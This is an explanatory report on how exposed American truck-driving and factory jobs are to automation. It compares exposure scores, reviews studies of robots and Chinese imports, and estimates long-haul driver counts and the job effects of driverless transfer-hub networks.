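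The claim that truck driver is the most common job in most American states also relies on the broad category of drivers. It goes back to a map that Quoctrung Bui made for NPR's *Planet Money*, which New Hampshire Public Radio's *Map* (2015) reproduced. Bui used Census Bureau data to show the most common job in every state from 1978 to 2014. Truck drivers led in nine states in 1978 and in 40 in 2000, the peak, according to Overdrive's *Where driving jobs have arisen since 1978*. By 2014 the number had fallen to 29.

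This result depended partly on how the map grouped jobs, according to the text beside it. The map combined all truck drivers with delivery drivers but counted primary and secondary school teachers separately. It also left out two catch-all groups, managers and salespeople "not elsewhere classified", because they were too vague to mean much. That was reasonable for a map meant to show recognizable jobs, but either group might otherwise have ranked first. The statistics site FlowingData's *Most Common Jobs, By State* (2018) made a similar comparison using household-survey data for 2015 to 2018, with the same exclusions. Drivers were again among the most common workers across the country, along with cashiers and retail workers.

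The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025 group occupations differently and give a different order. The largest single occupation was home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million employees, followed by retail salespeople and fast food and counter workers, with 3.9 million each. There were 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers. The three driving occupations together had 3.45 million employees, still fewer than any of the larger occupations listed here.

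Teachers would also outnumber heavy-truck drivers if counted as one occupation. Public schools alone employed about 1.2 million elementary, 550,000 middle and 910,000 secondary school teachers, excluding special education teachers. That is about 2.66 million teachers, roughly 600,000 more than the number of heavy-truck drivers on payrolls.

National totals do not directly refute a claim about states, but Texas is a good test because it had the most heavy-truck drivers of any state in May 2023, at 212,770. America by Numbers, a website that ranks occupations using federal data, lists more than twice as many fast food and counter workers there in 2025, at 460,530. Including light-truck drivers and driver/sales workers would bring the Texas driver total to only about 356,000, assuming the same ratio to heavy-truck drivers as nationally. These figures exclude the self-employed, but Texas would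 need about 100,000 self-employed drivers to close the gap.

The claim might still be true of a few states where trucking is unusually important. Arkansas had 27 heavy-truck drivers for every thousand jobs in May 2023, the highest rate of any state and twice the national average. Home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation nationally, have about the same share of jobs across the country. New York had fewer than seven heavy-truck drivers per thousand jobs. Cities differ even more than states. In Laredo, Texas, on the Mexican border, one job in twenty was driving a heavy truck.

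## Exposure: automation scores and the record in manufacturing

In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated a 79 percent probability that computers could take over heavy-truck driving. Transport jobs score well below the average occupation on measures built around language models, the technology behind chatbots. Heavy-truck drivers rank seventh among 774 occupations on a 2026 measure built around robots. Drivers' daily work changed far less over those years than their scores did. The scores differ because each measure compares the job with a different technology.

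### From tasks to a score

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each American occupation and the abilities it requires. Researchers choose a technology, rate each task or ability against it, and combine the ratings into one number per occupation.

To measure exposure to language models, many researchers follow *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task is directly exposed if a general-purpose model is enough, and indirectly exposed if the saving depends on extra software built around the model. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) gives examples of such labels, which a language model assigned and explained. The model labeled entering work descriptions in a time-tracking system as directly exposed because the task consists of text. It labeled gathering and analyzing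 customer data as only indirectly exposed because a general-purpose model may not have access to a company's internal systems.

The last step involves choosing how much weight to give indirect exposure. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed and two indirectly. Counting only direct exposure gives a score of 0.3, counting both kinds equally gives 0.5, and giving indirect exposure half weight gives 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions, according to the BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

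Physical work scores low on these measures almost by definition. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rated 17,951 pairs of occupation and task for how well software could learn them through trial and error. It gave a zero to any task that fundamentally requires a body, regardless of the task's other features. By that rule, steering a truck or bolting on a car door should score zero, even if a robot already does it.

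To cover such work, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, started from abilities instead of tasks. They used 78 documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and planning a path. A language model rated how closely each capability is related to each of O*NET's 52 human abilities. They rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1 and added up the 16 ratings for each ability. Spatial orientation, or knowing where one is in relation to other objects, scored highest at 11.75, and written expression scored lowest at 0.31.

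An occupation's score is the weighted average of these sums:

score = Σ (relatedness × importance × level) / Σ (importance × level)

Importance is how much an ability matters in the job, and level is how much of it the job demands. A hypothetical job that used only spatial orientation (11.75) and written expression (0.31), with four times as much weight on spatial orientation, would score (4 × 11.75 + 0.31) / 5 = 9.46. With the weights reversed, it would score 2.60. Heavy-truck driving ranks so high because it depends on spatial orientation, depth perception and precise vehicle control, all closely related to what roboticists are trying to build.

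The ratings came from a language model, so Sartor and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second one. The two sets of ratings matched moderately well on individual pairs of capability and ability, with a correlation of 0.81, and the resulting occupation scores matched almost perfectly, at 0.98, because the errors largely cancel when the formula averages over 52 abilities. A survey of seven people raised the separate problem that a model can put jobs in the right order but score them all too high or too low. Sartor and colleagues therefore advise using the scores only to rank occupations.

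They also averaged the scores across each industry's workforce. Truck transportation came second among 250 industries, behind logging. Four manufacturing industries made the top 20: yarn mills, makers of clothing accessories, sawmills, and household textile mills. None of the four belongs to the six groups, including food and chemicals, that provide most factory jobs.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

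The most famous score is based on far fewer human judgments. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. They labeled an occupation 1 if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O*NET traits and applied it to 702 occupations.

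The traits represent what Frey and Osborne considered the main engineering obstacles to automation. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stand for creativity, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stand for social intelligence. The model combines the traits into a single number *f*, which it converts into a probability:

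P = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent, and an *f* of 2 gives 88 percent. Heavy-truck drivers scored 79 percent, team assemblers 97 percent and machinists 65 percent. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70 percent as high-risk, and these made up about 47 percent of US employment.

The 79 percent is the estimated chance that heavy-truck driving belongs with the occupations labeled fully automatable, not the share of a trucker's tasks that machines can do. Multiplying it by the 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers on payrolls, which gives about 1.63 million, would not produce a count of threatened jobs or a forecast.

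None of the nine traits measures how hard it is to judge the movements of other traffic. Truck driving probably scored high in large part because it requires little originality or persuasion, but that is little evidence of whether a computer can handle a construction zone at night. The model's results also conflicted with some of its training labels. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, Frey and Osborne had labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. Surveyors, whom they had labeled automatable, got 38 percent. Some disagreement is normal in a statistical model, and Frey and Osborne hoped the model would correct errors in the labels. But so large a miss for servers suggests that the nine traits leave out something important about the job.

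### Drivers, assemblers and machinists

The table compares drivers, assemblers and machinists. Some figures are averages for a broader job family, which is transportation and material moving for drivers and production for assemblers and machinists. These averages are measured in standard deviations from the average occupation, which is set at zero.

| | Heavy-truck drivers | Team assemblers | Machinists |
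|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 79% | 97% | 65% |
| Language-model exposure, job family | −0.73 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Robotics exposure, job family | +1.01 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Robotics rank among 774 occupations | 7th | Below 20th | Below 20th |

Of the three occupations, Frey and Osborne rank assemblers as the most exposed to automation and drivers second. Drivers rank above both factory occupations in exposure to robots. All three belong to job families with low exposure to language models, while the families with high exposure work with text and numbers, such as law and computing. Across 22 job families, the rankings for exposure to robots and to language models are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93.

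Factory jobs differ in ways the family averages don't show. Machinists often program computer-controlled tools and work from technical drawings, so a language model could probably help them more than it could assemblers. A robot that repeatedly fits the same part does work much closer to an assembler's than to a machinist's.

A high robotics rank also doesn't mean a robot can do the job today. People who sew by hand are in the top five, although robots have trouble handling limp cloth, and airline pilots are 14th. Sartor and colleagues assumed the robot had each capability and asked only whether it was related to the abilities the job requires. They call the result an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work.

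Scores that describe present conditions can give the opposite result. O*NET asks workers to rate how automated their jobs already are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Heavy-truck drivers rated theirs at 22, below the average of 29.6, according to *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor*, a Brookings commentary from the years of the first self-driving truck demonstrations. Brookings treated the low rating as evidence that the work is hard to automate. It could equally mean that trucking has more automation ahead of it than an occupation where computers took over the routine work long ago.

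### From exposure to lost jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes exposure categories for every occupation in its employment projections, but warns against reading them as predictions. It combines three theoretical scores with two based on recorded AI use, one of them from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* explains the reasoning behind such scores using teachers, who are less exposed than fully remote workers because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom.

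The Bureau converts each score to a percentile rank and sorts occupations into four categories, from low to very high. It says the categories don't forecast employment or wages, estimate how many workers AI will replace, or give the probability that employers will adopt AI. The categories also don't distinguish between AI that does a task for workers and AI that helps them do it better. The theoretical scores are based on AI as it existed in mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the sources cover only language models. An occupation could therefore rate low even while companies build machines to do its main task.

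The Bureau uses a separate method for its projections. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau assumes technology will advance about as fast as in the past, and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. Most of those adjustments concern computing, the arts, business administration and law. The Bureau acknowledges that AI could speed up technological progress, which would make the assumption wrong.

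Cost is the largest gap between exposure and use in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which rated how well existing robots perform job tasks. The Korean journalist Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능*, reported the breakdown. Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, and robots can do 74 percent of that work under some conditions:

0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34, or about a third of all working time.

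Robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Many robots can work only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. Others can work in reasonably orderly places such as warehouses, and a few can work in unpredictable ones such as public roads. Driving is among the work most exposed to automation, and general repair is among the least.

Welding shows why the cost can be so high. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to Choi. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10 percent of tasks. They would then cost about 30 percent of today's price (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). The estimate assumes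 that the past trend continues, which might not happen if a robot could learn new tasks without expensive programming.

A worker may keep a job even when a cheap machine does most of it. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents can spend more time on a client's aims, which improves the service. Whether the firm keeps as many lawyers then depends on how much more work its clients bring. The same applies to a factory that becomes able to make parts more cheaply.

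The number of heavy-truck drivers on payrolls grew by 18 percent from 2017 to 2025, even though Frey and Osborne had rated the occupation high-risk in 2013. This growth does not refute their score, which had no firm date and left out cost and law. But a young person in 2013 could not have used the score to judge whether trucking would offer work for the next twelve years.

### Factory work and the decline since 1979

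Manufacturing offers a much longer test, because factories have been replacing manual work with machines for generations. The three occupations below make up about 13 percent of the sector's workforce, and all production and related workers together make up 69 percent.

| Occupation in manufacturing | Employees, 2025 | Median hourly pay | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team assemblers | 1,074,240 | $22.19 | Put products or components together, often rotating among stations |
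| Inspectors, testers and sorters | 382,920 | $23.69 | Measure and test products, and remove faulty ones |
| Machinists | 241,490 | $28.14 | Set up and run machine tools that cut parts to exact dimensions |

A machine that replaces a machinist saves 27 percent more in hourly wages than one that replaces an assembler. But there are more than four assemblers for every machinist, and their work is more repetitive, so a developer can sell the same machine many more times.

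Employers can also change the work to suit the machine. Frey and Osborne point out that the assembly line turned the varied work of an artisan's shop into short, repetitive tasks. Their example from warehousing is Kiva Systems, a robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could work out where they were without having to recognize their surroundings. A factory job can therefore become more exposed when engineers simplify it, even if robotics hasn't advanced.

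Manufacturing employment peaked in June 1979. In the payroll survey, it declined slowly until 2000, fell steeply over the next ten years and has partly recovered since.

| | Manufacturing employees | Share of nonfarm payroll jobs |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979, the peak | 19.6 million | 22% |
| 2000 | 17.3 million | 13% |
| Early 2010, the low | 11.5 million | 9% |
| October 2026 | 12.7 million | 8% |

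Manufacturing lost about 2.3 million jobs from 1979 to 2000, or some 110,000 a year. It lost 5.8 million from 2000 to 2010, or 580,000 a year. Assembly work was repetitive and physical throughout, so exposure alone cannot explain why jobs were lost five times as fast after 2000, or why employment grew again after 2010.

Exposure is more predictive over longer periods. Anthropic found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years. But this is a correlation across occupations, and many of the same jobs made goods that foreign factories could also make, so economists have tried to separate the effects of robots from those of imports.

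### Robots, Chinese imports and computer statistics

The best-known evidence that robots reduce employment comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its initial mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had added per worker. Places with many car workers were highly exposed, because carmakers bought the most robots.

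An American industry might buy robots for the same reason that it cuts staff, such as a change in demand, so a simple comparison could mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in several European countries to predict adoption in the United States. This isolated the part of the increase in US adoption that came from advances in robotics available everywhere, rather than from events in American industry.

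They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is about 3.3 fewer jobs per robot nationwide. The loss within the affected zone was larger, about six jobs per robot, but other places gained from cheaper goods. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in the period they studied, or about 120,000 robots:

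120,000 × 3.3 = about 400,000 jobs.

Critics have questioned how far these results generalize. Carmaking had a large share of the robots and was in trouble for other reasons, although Acemoglu and Restrepo still found job losses when they analyzed other industries separately. Comparing places also shows only how the exposed zones did relative to the rest. The economists had to model trade between zones to get a national figure, so the 3.3 estimate depends on that model.

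Studies of other countries have found smaller effects on total employment. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots raised productivity across 17 countries without significantly reducing total hours worked. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots eliminated factory jobs, but new service jobs made up for the losses. American workers may have had more trouble moving to other jobs, or the studies' methods may differ too much for a direct comparison.

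Even at face value, 400,000 jobs is about 7 percent of the 5.8 million that manufacturing lost from 2000 to 2010. The periods don't match exactly, and the 400,000 includes jobs outside factories, so robots' share of the factory losses was probably even smaller. But the estimate covers only industrial robots, not other labor-saving automation such as computer-controlled machine tools, conveyor systems and software.

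David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied competition from China over the same years in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They also compared commuting zones, by the share of employment in industries where Chinese imports had surged. A town that made furniture was much more exposed than one that made cement. They used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand.

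For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed roughly a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to competition from Chinese imports. In a later study with Acemoglu and others, they estimated that the whole economy lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011, at least five times the estimate for robots.

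The timing also fits imports better than robots. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, near the start of the collapse, while robots had been spreading through car plants since the 1980s. But the import estimates have the same weakness as the robot estimates, because they also infer the national effect from comparisons between places. Robert Feenstra and colleagues later calculated that growth in US exports had created enough jobs to offset much of the loss. Chinese competition also can't explain all of the long decline. Manufacturing's share of employment was falling decades before 2001, and it also fell in Germany and Japan, which exported more than they imported. The share falls because people spend more of their income on services as they grow richer, and because factories need fewer workers for each product over time.

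Many economists nevertheless blamed automation for the collapse because official statistics showed factory output growing while employment fell. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, challenged this explanation in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), showing that much of the growth came from the computer and electronics industry and from the way statisticians measure its output.

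When a new computer is twice as powerful as last year's model and costs the same, statisticians count it as more output. A plant that ships the same number of computers with the same staff can therefore show a large rise in productivity, even though no machine has replaced anyone. Suppose computers make up a tenth of manufacturing output and their measured output grows by 40 percent in a year, while every other industry stands still. Total manufacturing output still rises by 4 percent:

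0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0% = 4%.

The adjustment for quality is legitimate because buyers do get a better computer. But the total is misleading when used as evidence that factories in general are making more with fewer people. Houseman found that without the computer industry, manufacturing output had grown far more slowly than the economy as a whole, and hardly at all after 2000. Output per worker can also rise because of trade rather than automation, when a factory moves its most labor-intensive steps abroad.

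Houseman's argument undercuts a popular piece of evidence that automation cut factory jobs, but it does not prove that automation had little effect. A factory can install robots and lose sales to imports in the same year, so that its output stays flat while employment falls. The evidence that Chinese competition contributed to the collapse in employment after 2000 is stronger than the evidence that robots did. Even so, imports probably account for well under half of the lost jobs, and the recession of 2007–2009 added greatly to the losses.

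### Robots and AI in factories now

Newer research follows individual workers instead of places, which shows who gains and loses when an employer buys robots. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses Dutch records that link employers to employees from 2009 to 2020. Workers whose tasks robots could take over, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, had lower earnings and employment after their employers adopted robots. Their colleagues in other jobs gained, so a study of total employment alone could miss both effects.

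About half of these differences came from who worked at the firms. Companies that adopt robots tend to hire people with higher earning potential even before the robots arrive, particularly for jobs that the robots don't affect. Ignoring this would mean attributing to robots some of the gains that these recruits would have had anyway. American employers can lay people off more easily than Dutch ones, so the effects may differ in size in US factories.

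Robots can also harm workers who keep their jobs, which employment counts don't measure. In the United States, people have become much less likely to move into a better-paid occupation since 2000, and Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, attribute part of this to industrial robots. If a plant automates the machine operator's job that an assembler would have been promoted to, the assembler keeps the same job and wage but loses that path to higher pay. Petrova and colleagues found that people whose expected lifetime earnings fall also invest less in housing and pursue less education.

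*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, is one of the few large American studies of AI software in factories. They used Census Bureau data and found that manufacturers' productivity typically fell after they adopted AI, then improved later. Production lines, staff training and data systems have to change before the software raises productivity. Sartor and colleagues cite research that found AI deeply integrated in only 11 percent of S&P 500 firms, a group that includes companies outside manufacturing.

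Official figures for 2025 and 2026 show no rapid replacement of factory workers. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports quarterly changes in manufacturing productivity at annual rates of 3.5, −3.6, 2.2 and 2.4 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, which compound to an increase of about 1.1 percent over the year. Output rose about 1.6 percent over the same period, and hours worked rose 0.5 percent. Output grew at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and more than half of that growth came from additional hours.

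In July 2026, manufacturers had 608,000 job openings, up from 492,000 in June, and hired slightly more workers than they lost. The number of production workers fell over the year to October, but they worked longer hours, so total hours rose.

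## Long-haul work: the part of driving that automation targets

Developers designed the first driverless trucks for long highway trips, which most heavy-truck drivers don't make. Estimates of the number who do range from under 300,000 to about 500,000, out of more than two million, largely because definitions of long-haul work differ. How many of those jobs automation could eliminate also depends on how loads get to and from the highway, since someone still has to move them.

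### Why developers began with highways

Interstate highways have no cyclists, crosswalks or traffic lights. Engineers and other specialists told Viscelli in 2018 that trucks might drive themselves on a few stretches of highway within three years, but most thought safe and reliable local driving was still decades away. Highways are harder in one respect, because a truck's sensors have to detect hazards early. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds and needs a long distance to stop.

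The business case mattered at least as much. A truck that could drive itself only on highways could still earn money, because highways make up most of a long trip, while a taxi with the same limitation would have few customers. Federal rules require long-haul drivers to rest for 10 hours between shifts, and the truck usually sits idle during that time. Viscelli thought a driverless truck might do twice as much highway work. The carriers with the most long-haul freight also had the most trouble keeping drivers, who often spend weeks away from home.

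Short trips benefit much less from automation. If one person has to drive the load to the highway and another has to collect it at the far end, each handover takes time and labor. Two handovers add little to a 500-mile trip, but on a 50-mile trip they could take longer than the drive.

### How many drivers work long-haul

No official occupation code covers only long-haul drivers, since code 53-3032 includes local work too. The industry code for long-distance general freight carriers, 48412, includes those carriers' office staff and leaves out private fleets. Researchers have therefore used several other definitions.

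Long-haul work can be defined by distance. Viscelli counts trips of more than 150 miles as long-haul. Gittleman and Monaco (2019), in *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, set the threshold at 201 miles and calculated that roughly a quarter of heavy trucks worked at or beyond that distance, which implied about 450,000 drivers. They used the Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks owners how far each truck usually operates from its home base.

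That survey counts trucks, and some long-haul trucks have two drivers who take turns. Five refrigerated carriers in Viscelli's data used 16,231 drivers for 12,563 tractors, or about 1.3 per tractor. Long-haul's share of trucks may therefore understate its share of drivers. The data are also from 2002, and online shopping has added many short trips since then, so applying the old share to today's drivers may overstate long-haul work. The survey's newest round, for 2021, is a better basis for a current share, though it still counts vehicles.

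Long-haul work could also sensibly be defined by nights away from home, but the occupation survey does not record them, and distance is a poor substitute. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours in a shift. At an average of 50 miles an hour, that is 550 miles, enough to reach a customer 275 miles away and return the same day. Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, planned the company's distribution centers so that trucks could reach the stores and return within a day. Some of the drivers on these routes could count as long-haul by distance even though they sleep at home.

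Long-haul work can also be defined more narrowly, by type of employer. Burks and Monaco estimated that long-distance truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for other companies, employed between a sixth and a quarter of all heavy-truck drivers. *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), from Torc, a self-driving truck developer majority-owned by Daimler Truck, puts long-haul drivers at about 400,000 of 3.3 million truck drivers.

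| Source | Who counts | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gittleman and Monaco | Drivers on hauls of 201 miles or more | About 450,000 |
| Burks and Monaco | Drivers in long-distance truckload, for-hire | About 290,000 to 440,000 in 2017 |
| Torc | Long-haul drivers | About 400,000 |
| Viscelli | Drivers on trips over 150 miles with few specialized tasks, mostly at large carriers | 294,000 |

The range for Burks and Monaco comes from applying their shares to the 1.75 million heavy-truck drivers on payrolls in 2017. Applied to the 2,062,040 on payrolls in May 2025, the same shares give:

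2,062,040 ÷ 6 = about 344,000, and 2,062,040 ÷ 4 = about 516,000.

These are rough figures, because private fleets have grown faster than trucking firms since 2017 and the truckload share has probably shrunk.

### Why the loss would not be in the millions

Gittleman and Monaco wrote their paper to rebut predictions that automation would soon eliminate two or three million trucking jobs. They pointed out that the predictions overcounted truckers, that drivers do more than drive, and that technical and legal limits restricted which trucks could go without a driver.

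Gittleman and Monaco based their estimate on Level 4 automation, because Level 3 still needs a driver and they knew of nobody testing Level 5. The companies working on Level 4 were focusing on the interstate part of long trips and leaving the first and last miles to people. Gittleman and Monaco therefore counted the 450,000 long-haul jobs as those that could be lost and considered most other driving jobs safe for now. They expected some of the long-haul drivers to find local driving work, though perhaps in different places.

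They also raised practical problems, which Land Line summarized. Trucks often break down, so a driverless fleet needs mechanics who can reach it anywhere on its route and someone to protect the cargo while a truck is stopped. At the time, few states had laws on self-driving vehicles, and interstate trucking is also subject to federal rules.

The correction to the count is the most durable part of their case, because the limits on technology and law could change, and an estimate based on them would then no longer hold. The argument about other tasks applies to some drivers much more than others. In a federal survey of job requirements that they used, 42 percent of tractor-trailer jobs required heavy physical strength, mainly for loading and unloading. But the survey covers all tractor-trailer drivers, and those who haul full trailers between large warehouses rarely handle the freight.

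### Which long-distance jobs are most exposed

Viscelli identified four kinds of long-distance trucking that could use trucks that drive themselves only on highways. To qualify, the work had to include long, uninterrupted highway stretches and few other tasks, and the companies doing it had to be large enough to buy the trucks and learn to run them.

Truckload carriers take a full trailer directly from one customer to another. Most of this freight travels in dry vans, which are plain box trailers, and some in refrigerated trailers. Less-than-truckload carriers combine several customers' shipments. Their local drivers bring the freight to a terminal, and "linehaul" drivers take full trailers from one terminal to the next. Parcel companies such as UPS and FedEx work similarly.

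Because no dataset counts drivers by segment, Viscelli divided each segment's revenue at large firms by the revenue that a typical driver brings in.

| Segment | Revenue of large firms | Revenue per driver | Drivers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-van truckload | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Refrigerated truckload | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
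| Parcel linehaul | Not used | Not used | 32,000 |
| Total | | | 294,000 |

The less-than-truckload estimate is about 127,000 drivers, and Viscelli assumed that 40 percent of them drove linehaul. For parcels, he counted the UPS and FedEx tractors that did not seem to be used for less-than-truckload work.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are fairly uncertain. Viscelli excluded one large dry-van carrier, Heartland Express, because its reported figures looked wrong. Including it would lower revenue per driver to about $153,000 and raise the dry-van estimate to 200,000. The linehaul share at less-than-truckload firms ranged from 20 to 45 percent, or about 25,000 to 57,000 drivers. About 9,000 of the parcel tractors might only make short runs to airports. Using all the low values gives about 259,000 drivers, and using all the high values gives about 325,000.

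The larger uncertainty is about small carriers. Viscelli counted drivers at the 86 largest dry-van carriers and the 32 largest refrigerated carriers, leaving out smaller ones because they would struggle to buy driverless trucks. But he also expected cheap driverless service to take over most long-distance dry-van and refrigerated freight within 25 years. A small carrier that loses its customers to that service will need fewer drivers even if it never buys a driverless truck. The 294,000 figure therefore estimates how many drivers work for employers that might automate, and total job losses could be higher.

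The total includes 83,000 linehaul jobs, which were among the best in trucking. Less-than-truckload drivers averaged about $69,000 a year, compared with $47,000 to $54,000 in truckload, and many belonged to a union.

Viscelli left out flatbeds, tankers and other specialized trucks because their drivers have more to do at each stop. He also left out most private fleets, whose drivers often take goods from a distribution center into a city and unload them at a store.

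### What drivers do besides driving

Driving may take up only about half of the working time in many of the jobs that Viscelli considered most at risk. Drivers spend much of the rest waiting, which is consistent with his point that they have few other tasks. Unloading one trailer and loading the next can take a total of six to eight hours, including the wait.

Most of the driver's other tasks take place before the truck reaches the highway or after it leaves, so a person can do them without being in the cab for the whole trip.

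| Task | Does it need a person in the cab on the highway? |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck and trailer | No. Yard workers can do it before and after the trip. |
| Coupling the trailer and fueling | No. Yard workers or local drivers can do both. |
| Securing the load | Usually not in a closed van. Straps and chains on a flatbed can loosen, so someone may have to stop and tighten them. |
| Logs and paperwork | No. Software can record the trip, and a truck without a driver has no driving hours to log. |
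| Dealing with customers | No. The local driver or an office can do it. |
| Loading and unloading | No. It happens at the customer's dock. |
| Noticing a soft tire or shifting load | Often not. Sensors can detect both. |
| Fixing a tire or other breakdown | No, but a mechanic has to reach the truck. |
| Guarding freight after a breakdown | Perhaps. Cameras and a quick response may not deter thieves as well as a person. |

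The tasks that remain on the highway are rare but hard to handle without a driver. When a truck breaks down, a driver can put out warning triangles, describe the fault to a mechanic and sometimes fix it. A carrier without drivers needs people spread along the route, which it can afford only where it runs enough trucks. Driverless trucks are therefore better suited to busy freight corridors than to scattered trips.

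Keeping a person aboard would avoid most of these problems. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has promoted a version in which the driver handles local roads and sleeps in the back while the truck drives itself on the highway. In Viscelli's example of a typical 500-mile load, the highway portion takes about nine hours, so the truck arrives before the driver has finished the required 10-hour break. The driver would then have to work at irregular times, after trying to sleep in a moving vehicle. Viscelli considered this arrangement undesirable for most freight, although it might suit loads that need an expert at both ends.

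In another arrangement, a person drives the first truck of a convoy and several driverless trucks follow it. That person could deal with breakdowns and bad weather for the whole convoy. This arrangement would preserve some long-haul jobs, probably better ones, but few developers were pursuing it in 2018.

### One load through two transfer hubs

The arrangement that Viscelli thought most likely uses transfer hubs, yards near highway exits where people hand trailers over to driverless trucks. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, simulated such a network with real orders from the logistics company Ryder. Dividing their totals by the 437 orders that they sent through the network gives an average load, which would travel as follows:

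1. A local driver collects the loaded trailer from the customer and takes it to a nearby hub.
2. The driver leaves the trailer there, and a driverless tractor takes it over. The simulation allows 30 minutes for this.
3. The driverless truck hauls the trailer 210 miles to a hub near the destination.
4. The truck hands over the trailer, which takes another 30 minutes, and goes to its next load.
5. A second local driver takes the trailer to the receiving customer. The two local legs add up to 67 miles.

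The load travels 277 miles in all, although the direct route is only 221. The network still saves money, mainly because a driverless truck does not have to take a driver home after delivery, so it can pick up another load at the same hub or one nearby. In Ryder's existing operation, the driver of each of these loads returned with an empty trailer.

| Average per load, including empty miles | Ryder's existing operation | With transfer hubs |
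|---|---|---|
| Miles with a human driver | 442 | 89 |
| Driverless miles | 0 | 311 |
| Cost | $885 | $645 |

If a mile costs $2.00 with a driver and $1.50 without one, the load costs $240 less, a saving of 27 percent. If driverless miles also cost $2.00, the load would still cost 10 percent less, because the trucks would cover 400 miles instead of 442.

The fall in human driving matters more for jobs than the saving does. A person drives 80 percent fewer miles for each load that moves to the network, but working hours would fall by less because local roads are slower.

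### What the Ryder studies assumed

The simulation used data from Ryder's dedicated transportation business, which provides trucks and drivers for particular customers. The data covered 2,090 orders that began in the first week of October 2019 and stayed within seven southeastern states. The average trip was 431 miles, which seems to include the return journey, because the 437 orders in the network averaged 442 miles in total but only 221 with freight aboard.

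Many of these drivers could probably finish the round trip in a day, so the freight that suited the hubs well was not mainly the kind that keeps people on the road for weeks. Some of the jobs at stake would not count as long-haul if the term were defined by nights away.

Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck focused on 494 orders with a single delivery and an empty return. With 50 driverless trucks and 17 hubs, 437 of those orders were cheaper to send through the network. With 30 hubs, the number rose to 468. Savings ranged from 27 to 40 percent, depending on the number of hubs and on whether a driverless mile cost 25 or 40 percent less than an ordinary one.

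A larger study, *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024), covered the whole country for four weeks. It used 6,842 Ryder loads that traveled an average of 242 miles one way, 100 hubs and 50 to 250 driverless trucks. Savings ranged from 20 percent, with 50 trucks and the smaller discount per mile, to 37 percent, with 250 trucks and the larger discount. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 trucks.

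With 100 trucks and the smaller discount, 4,828 loads went through the hubs, and the other 2,014 stayed with a driver for the whole trip because that was cheaper or no driverless truck was free. Human drivers covered about 1.26 million miles, down from 3.31 million:

1 − 1.26 ÷ 3.31 = 62 percent fewer miles.

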